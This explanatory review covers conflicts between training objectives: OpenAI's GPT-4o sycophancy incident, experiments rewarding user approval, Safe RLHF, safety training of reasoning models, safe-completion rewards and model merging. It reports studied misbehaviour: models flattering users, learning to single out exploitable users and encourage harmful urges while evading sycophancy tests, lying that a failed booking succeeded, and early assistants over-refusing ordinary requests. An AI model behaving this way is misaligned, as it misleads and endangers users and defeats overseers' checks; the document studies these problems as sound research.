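OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of its tests was designed to measure sycophancy, even though OpenAI had already instructed models in its Model Spec not to be sycophantic. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a sycophancy test was feasible, as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed one in 2022.

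OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Among other things, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had used as a reward. This made the tests a poor check on the new reward, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

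Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had narrowed many versions down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released this version.

OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" and some were concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the subjective judgment of a few experts, which it later called the wrong decision.

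OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and explain its updates and their known limitations more fully.

These promises mostly concern detecting a bad model. OpenAI had said less about the rewards themselves. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It did not say that it would stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outside verification.

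### The evidence for dilution

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published an ablation, which would mean retraining the model without one of the changes. To test whether the combination caused the problem, it could train four versions of the model: one with neither of two suspect changes, two with one change each, and one with both. Without this comparison, several other explanations remain possible.

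One possible explanation is that a single reward had too much weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. In the invented example, one new reward with a weight above 0.5 is enough to make the agreeable answer win. That would still be interference between approval and accuracy, but it would not require two changes that were each harmless alone.

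The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's quick fix on the Sunday is consistent with this explanation, although new instructions can also suppress behaviour that comes from training.

The March update that OpenAI went back to, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April changes can therefore explain at most the increase in sycophancy from GG to the April update, HH.

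OpenAI also describes the thumbs-up data differently in its two statements. In the first, it presents the data as a normal part of how it trains its models, while in the second it calls them an additional reward in this update. If OpenAI had already used them in some form, the important change may have been their weight or the way it used them.

### Training on users' reactions

The closest published substitute for the missing ablation comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the company's chatbot. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The third reward was the predicted chance that a user would give a response a heart emoji, which users did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts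 from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained for hearts also scored lower on safety. Their tone became more cheerful, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. Users tend to give hearts when a conversation ends warmly, so the model had learned to end conversations.

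The experiment supports part of OpenAI's account. Adding a reward for approval to fixed rewards for other qualities made the model more popular and less helpful, and the effect grew with the approval reward's weight. But Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and they added only one reward, so they could not test whether two changes that are safe alone cause harm together.

It is also unclear how much of the lost helpfulness was a trade-off. Han and colleagues say that a loss seems unavoidable with a fixed amount of training, because effort spent on hearts leaves less for the other rewards. But they generally found that helpfulness and hearts were positively correlated, so longer training might recover some of the loss. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a response scores highly on helpfulness. That would probably stop the unnecessary goodbyes, but they left it for later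 work.

User feedback can teach a model much worse behaviour if some users reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

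This result is relevant to OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference in scores disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. In a booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

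The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice. Ratings from real users do show a similar bias. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at conversations with Claude in which the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or script important personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had higher thumbs-up rates than average. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Problems this rare would barely change the results of an A/B test that reports only averages.

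### When training increases agreement

User ratings don't always favour agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it. A small amount of training changes p by about

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

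where β measures the strength of training. This is the covariance law applied to agreement. The model becomes more sycophantic if responses that agree earn more on average than responses that correct the user. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model that already corrects the user almost every time changes little. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1%.

With stronger training, a few agreeable responses with very high rewards can matter more than the averages, so a reward that favours honesty on average can still increase sycophancy.

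The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available *reward models*, which predict human preferences. On 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the others. Optimising a reward for approval can therefore make a model more honest on some questions and less honest on others.

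Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a user with a false belief may think an answer that agrees with it is correct. ChatGPT users do this, whereas a company can pay people to rate answers to prompts that others wrote. The researchers have not tested this idea, but it could explain why adding thumbs-up data might increase sycophancy even if the primary reward also came from human preferences.

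### Whether a model can be both liked and accurate

A model can often correct a user's mistake kindly and still win approval, so a loss of accuracy may come from how developers train for approval rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the two. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested something close to this. They rewrote chatbots' responses from real conversations in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

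The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Yet the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A sycophantic model can therefore also pass offline evaluations that rely on such tests.

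Training for style did not always reduce accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm training examples were not designed to reward false answers. The models seem to have learned to agree with users along with the warm style, perhaps because the two often go together in human writing. This suggests the loss of accuracy is at least partly avoidable, but the researchers did not produce a model that was both as warm as the warm models and as accurate as the originals.

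They also found smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy when they only instructed models to be warm. A system prompt can therefore make a model less accurate without new training, which makes McLaughlin's explanation of part of the GPT-4o problem more plausible.

OpenAI's later experience suggests that user approval does conflict with some kinds of honesty. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so users may have disliked its tone more than its honesty.

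Users may also like sycophancy because they don't notice its effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that, in a *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), sycophantic responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI and their preference for it. Later user ratings might therefore also miss the harm, and OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would help only to the extent that users eventually notice bad advice.

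### Later models and a possible correction

Sycophancy has not clearly declined since the incident. Every language model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave more reasons for a user's position than against it. Sycophancy trended slightly upward among models released since 2024, though this could easily be due to chance. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

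Sycophancy scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A model may give more reasons for a user's view than against it because the user is right.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making agreement more common, and prove that, among corrections that meet this condition, it changes the trained model the least. In the invented example with both new rewards, a penalty of 0.04 is enough because it makes the two answers' scores equal, but this leaves the agreeable answer's probability at the 50% it had before training.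 Lowering it to 12%, as the primary reward alone does, would require a penalty of 0.24.

They have not tried this exact penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several responses. Their experiment did not establish whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. The method also requires knowing which of a user's beliefs are false and detecting when a response endorses them. A model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

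## Helpfulness and harmlessness in chat assistants

The rewards OpenAI used to train GPT-4o included helpfulness and safety, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a weapon help the user but may harm other people, while a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Developers have tried combining the two objectives in one reward, setting a limit on harm, and training for safety in a separate stage. How much the objectives conflict also depends on what developers count as a good response to a dangerous request.

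### Separate data for each objective

Researchers at Anthropic measured the conflict early on in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They collected separate human judgments for each objective. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a language model for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into assisting with crimes or using abusive language, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful response.

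The researchers used these choices to train reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance (50%) at picking the better response in the other kind. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness data tended to give a higher score to the more harmful of two responses to a red-teaming prompt.

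Training on a mixture largely solved this problem. The reward models learned to give higher scores to useful answers when requests were ordinary and to polite refusals when requests were harmful. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models classify requests more accurately. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

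Training an assistant with these rewards was harder. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easy to learn and earns a very high harmlessness score, while being helpful takes much longer to learn. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The resulting assistants were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone.

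The researchers' data collection had made the problem worse. Workers chose the more harmful response, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to write an excellent reply to a harmful request. Such a reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers call "hostage negotiation". They recommend asking workers to choose the best response instead. At least some of the lost helpfulness was therefore probably avoidable.

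### Training with a limit on harm

Developers who use a weighted sum have to decide how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm instead and make the model as helpful as they can within it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their workers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. The researchers trained one model to predict a reward R from the helpfulness rankings. They trained another to predict a cost C, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The objective is to

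maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where E is the average over prompts and the model's responses, and d is a safety margin. With a margin of 0, the average cost may not be above 0. With a margin of 3, it may not be above −3.

To solve this, the researchers use a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a price on harm. Training pushes the model towards responses with a high value of R − λC. After each update, λ changes according to

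ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(E[C] + d),

where α controls how fast it moves. The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model is safely within it.

In the first round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the model can either answer in detail, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, or refuse, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. (These scores are invented.) If the model answers 75% of the time, one update works like this:

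1. The average cost is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1, which is over the limit of 0.
2. With λ at 1, the detailed answer scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the refusal scores 0 + 2 = 2. The update therefore makes the harmful answer slightly more likely.
3. Because the model is over the limit, ln λ rises by 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01, which raises λ to about 1.01.

The refusal scores higher once λ passes 1.25. This takes 21 updates if the average cost stays at 1, and fewer if the model gets worse. The harmful answer then becomes less likely, and λ starts to fall when the average cost drops below 0.

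A fixed weighted sum uses the same formula, R − λC, but never changes λ. In this example, a λ of 1 trains the model always to answer, and a λ of 2 trains it always to refuse. Developers could in principle find a suitable weight by trial and error, but the best weight may change as the model changes. COVER, the reweighting method tested on mathematics problems, also adjusts weights during training, but it can only raise them.

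Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. This suggests a fixed weight causes some avoidable loss. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 judged the responses and the researchers tried no weights between 2 and 5.

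"Safe RLHF" (Dai et al., 2023) trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score below a limit. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's response to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Not all of this improvement comes from the limit, because the second and third rounds also used new red-teaming prompts.

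### What an average limit allows

In the example, a model that gives the harmful answer half the time has an average cost of 0. It meets the limit, and no other policy that meets it earns a higher reward. A very safe response to one prompt can offset a harmful response to another in the same way. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every response, but this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. In the later rounds they used a margin of 3, which makes such offsetting harder. In the example, a margin of 1 would reduce the share of harmful answers from a half to a quarter.

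The limit also depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which misjudged whether a response was safe about 15% of the time in the second and third rounds. Even if the cost model were perfect, training might not meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address these weaknesses. One meets the limit with high probability, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

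### Safety training after reasoning training

Safe RLHF trains for helpfulness and harmlessness together, but developers often train for one and then the other. If the later stage has no reward or examples for the earlier objective, nothing in the training directly prevents the model from getting worse at it.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained three such models, each with 32 billion parameters and derived from the same Qwen model, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal follows. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it responds.

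The researchers measured accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and harmfulness as the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. These are the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B:

| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
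| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Each training stage damaged what the model had learned before. Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Training on DirectRefusal then almost eliminated them, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain instead lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but it left the share of harmful answers almost twice as high as before reasoning training.

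Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train in this order. But their results for another model, LIMO-32B, show that at least some of the loss was avoidable, because the model did better on both objectives without the safety training. Training it on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on the science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly raised its share of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

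The third model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on the science questions after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the Qwen model already wrote. But the safety training also reduced harmful answers by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Whether the loss of reasoning is avoidable

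Later experiments support the idea that unfamiliar examples cause part of the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. The model's average accuracy fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the safety dataset. When the researchers rewrote the DirectRefusal examples to be closer to the model's own writing, accuracy after training was 48.7%, still 9 points below the original model's.

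The training method also matters. Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses word by word. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that this can disturb the model's general reasoning, because the model has to learn every word even though only a few may determine whether a response is safe. The paper proposes training the model on its own responses, with the corrections concentrated on the words that matter for safety. This gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

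Developers can also restrict how much fine-tuning changes the model. A common method is LoRA, which learns a small, structured adjustment to the weights instead of changing them all freely. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that training on refusals with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. But in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), training with LoRA on SafeChain lowered accuracy on mathematics by about 20%, even though the training data also included examples of ordinary reasoning.

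The same researchers had more success with a method that tries to reactivate the safe behaviour that reasoning training has suppressed, instead of teaching it again from examples. The method reduced harmful answers to nearly zero on two standard tests and lowered accuracy by less than 3%, so most of the 20% loss was avoidable on these models.

Another approach removes the part of each safety update that would affect general ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this by projecting gradients, much as ORPG does for objectives trained together. The protection is approximate because it relies on how performance responds to very small changes in the model, and small errors can add up over a long training run.

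Safety training with reinforcement learning may avoid the loss in reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, supervised safety training made reasoning worse, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. How much reasoning training harms safety may also depend on the method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe.

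Model size doesn't explain these differences well. In the Anthropic experiments, training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse at standard language tests but generally improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues' models had 32 billion parameters and still lost a great deal of performance.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other. The experiments on reasoning models support this. Large losses of usefulness are common after supervised safety training, but much of the loss disappears with different examples or a different training method.

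### From refusals to safe completions

Developers can also reduce the conflict by changing what they reward. OpenAI used to train its models to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company switched to rewarding the safety and helpfulness of the response itself.

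The old approach works badly for *dual-use* questions, which people can ask for good or bad reasons. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite fireworks from a distance. The o3 model answered in full when the question was worded neutrally and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. General guidance without the dangerous details would have been better than either response, but the old reward depended only on whether the model had correctly refused.

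The new reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 if the response fully follows OpenAI's content policy and 0 if it seriously breaks it. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and suggesting useful alternatives. The following invented scores compare the product with a weighted sum that gives helpfulness three quarters of the weight:

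| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The weighted sum favours the dangerous response, while the product gives it a score of zero, however helpful it is. The product is calculated separately for each response, so a safe response to one prompt can't offset a harmful response to another, as it can under Safe RLHF's limit on average harm. Like other nonlinear rules, the product can also select a compromise that no weighted sum would.

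The method depends on giving good refusals some credit for helpfulness. If a refusal scored 0 for helpfulness, the product of its scores would also be 0, and training would not favour it over a dangerous answer. OpenAI rewards explanations and alternatives, which gives the model a way to improve after it has learned to refuse. Anthropic's 2022 data lacked this.

### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the old safety training and one with the new. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Another model graded the responses for safety and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The version with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on others. Its safe responses scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point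 higher on malicious ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A plain refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2 and useful alternatives get 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by adding the kind of content the new training rewards. That content may benefit some users, but the higher score doesn't mean the model helped them with what they asked for.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check, since they did not see OpenAI's content policy. On 2,000 prompts, most of them chosen to test how the models handle illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the new version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the old version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The new training seems to have made the model more helpful without making it less safe, which suggests that the old training had made it less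 helpful than safety required.

OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new training. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its unsafe responses were usually less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the training's effect than the controlled experiment.

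OpenAI produced all these results itself. Even in the controlled experiment, the new version learned from different example responses as well as a different reward, so it is unclear how much multiplying the scores helped. The new version was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activities, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that other researchers have also moved from teaching refusals towards improving the content of safe responses. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

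Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness remains whatever the reward. When OpenAI asked GPT-5 the neutrally worded question about fireworks, the model withheld the specifications, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. A professional planning a legal display would get less direct help from this response than from o3's. The model has to make this trade-off as long as it can't tell the professional from someone building a bomb.

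## Merging models that were trained separately

When developers train a model for reasoning and then for safety, the second stage can undo the first. They can avoid this by fine-tuning separate copies of one base model, each for a different objective, and then merging their weights into a single model. Merging takes some arithmetic and little or no further training. It also lets teams work at different times, with different training methods and without sharing their data. But fine-tuning may have changed the same weights in incompatible ways in different copies.

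### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the *task vector*, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus the base model's weights. It holds one number for each weight, the amount by which fine-tuning changed it. To merge several models, developers add up their task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, multiply the sum by a scaling factor λ, and add the result to the base:

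merged weights = base weights + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

With two models, a λ of 0.5 gives the plain average of their weights. Ilharco and colleagues instead chose λ by testing values on held-out data.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes merging image classifiers that were fine-tuned separately for eight tasks, such as recognising digits and traffic signs. The classifiers were merged by adding their task vectors, which are the changes fine-tuning made to each model's weights, to the original model. Merging two classifiers kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were mostly close to right angles to each other, so overall they neither reinforced nor cancelled one another much, which may be why they combined so well.

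### Opposite changes to one weight

Suppose training changed the same weight by +0.4 in one specialist model and by −0.3 in another. The average change is (0.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.05, which leaves the merged weight close to its base value. This is an eighth of the first model's change and is in the opposite direction to the second's. If the weight matters to both tasks, the merged model loses most of what both specialists learned there. With changes of +0.4 and +0.3, the average would have been 0.35, and the merged model would have kept most of the benefit for both tasks.

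A larger λ doesn't solve this. Restoring the first specialist's +0.4 would take a λ of 4, because the two changes add up to only 0.1. That would make every unopposed change four times too large and move the merged change further from the second specialist's.

This *sign conflict* resembles gradient conflict during training, but developers who merge finished models have only each specialist's final weights. Joint training might have found different weights that suited both tasks.

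### TIES-Merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest 20% of the changes and set the rest to zero. The researchers found that specialists performed about as well with only these changes as with all of them.
2. Choose a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total.
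3. Average the changes that agree. Ignore the zeros and any change with the other sign, then scale the result and add it to the base.

In the example, both changes are large enough to survive trimming. The positive total is larger, so the merged change is +0.4. If a third specialist had changed the weight by +0.02, trimming would remove that change, which would otherwise have pulled the average down to +0.21. The merged model keeps the first specialist's whole change to this weight and discards the second's. This works well only if each specialist's changes tend to be kept on the weights that matter most to its performance.

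Yadav and colleagues compared TIES with earlier ways of merging and with a model trained on all the tasks together. These are the average scores when they tuned each method on held-out data:

| Model | Tasks | Best earlier merge | TIES | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B | 11 language | 63.9 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| T5-base | 7 language | 73.2 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| T5-large | 7 language | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
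| ViT-B/32 | 8 image | 71.8 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 image | 84.5 | 86.0 | 93.5 |

TIES gained 0.7 to 3.6 points but stayed 6.7 to 15.3 points below joint training. It was also less reliable without held-out data to tune its settings. With fixed settings on T5-base, it scored 69.7, while adding the task vectors scored 73.2.

To see how much the signs mattered, the researchers took them from a jointly trained T0-3B model and otherwise merged the specialists as before. The score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the 71.4 that the specialists averaged on their own tasks. Most of the gap to joint training was therefore avoidable in this case. The result suggests that the larger total is a poor guide to the right sign, but it doesn't offer a practical remedy, since anyone who has the jointly trained model has no need to merge. In another test, omitting the sign step lowered the score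 by only 1.1 to 1.4 points, while leaving λ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score by 2.5 to 5.2.

### Methods since TIES

By 2025, TIES was no longer the best method on language models trained for clearly separate skills. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to specialise in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding or safety, then compared eight ways of merging them. Localize-and-Stitch, which finds the small set of weights that carries each skill and copies only the changes to those weights into the base model, consistently kept a high share of the specialists' performance. TIES and the plain addition of task vectors ranked in the middle.

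Dropping changes at random, as the DARE method does, worked less well. According to *Souper-Model* (2025), DARE's creators showed that they could discard 90–99% of a specialist's changes and scale up the rest without harming the specialist. But DARE tended to rank low in MergeBench, particularly on the larger models.

Developers who merge models from public collections face a harder problem, because those models may have overlapping or conflicting goals. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They measured average accuracy on 16 general tests. These are the changes from the base model after merging all 12:

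| Method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | +1.0 |
| TIES | +0.1 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.4 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.4 |
| Iso-C | −5.4 |

The last three methods use patterns across whole weight matrices instead of treating each weight separately. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions in the merged change. TSV-Merge keeps each model's strongest directions and removes the overlap between models, while Iso-C makes all the directions equally strong. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods, which Hitit and colleagues think made the models lose what they had learned.

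The comparison is somewhat unfair to TIES, because the researchers set its scaling factor to 0.1 and the factor for plain addition to 1. They chose these values in earlier tests, but a factor that small keeps a model close to its base regardless of what its task vectors contain. The comparison also measured general ability rather than the skills the 12 models were trained for, so a method could score badly and still be good at combining well-separated specialists.

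*Orthogonal Model Merging* (Yang, Shi and Liu, 2026) describes a newer method meant to stop opposed changes from shrinking each other. It treats part of each specialist's fine-tuning as a rotation of the base model's weight matrices, averages the rotations, and then enlarges the average to make up for the cancellation. The enlargement factor is the sum of the individual sizes divided by the size of the sum. For a single weight with changes of +0.4 and −0.3, the factor would be 0.7/0.1 = 7, which turns the average of 0.05 into 0.35. The method calculates one factor for a whole matrix, so it would usually be less extreme than this. The second specialist still doesn't get a negative change, so the correction restores the strength of the update without settling which specialist's direction is right.

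Yang and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary merging both on the specialists' own tasks and on other tasks. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapts the specialists before merging so that they combine better. None of these results shows that one method is best in general, and plain addition remains a strong choice for a mixed collection of models.

### Whether safety survives merging

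A developer might merge a safety-trained chat model with specialists in mathematics and coding. Simple averaging would cut each safety change to a third of its size, even where neither specialist had changed the same weight. TIES can remove a safety change altogether. If safety training changed a weight by −0.3 and each specialist changed it by +0.2, the positive changes total 0.4, which is larger than 0.3, so TIES discards the safety change.

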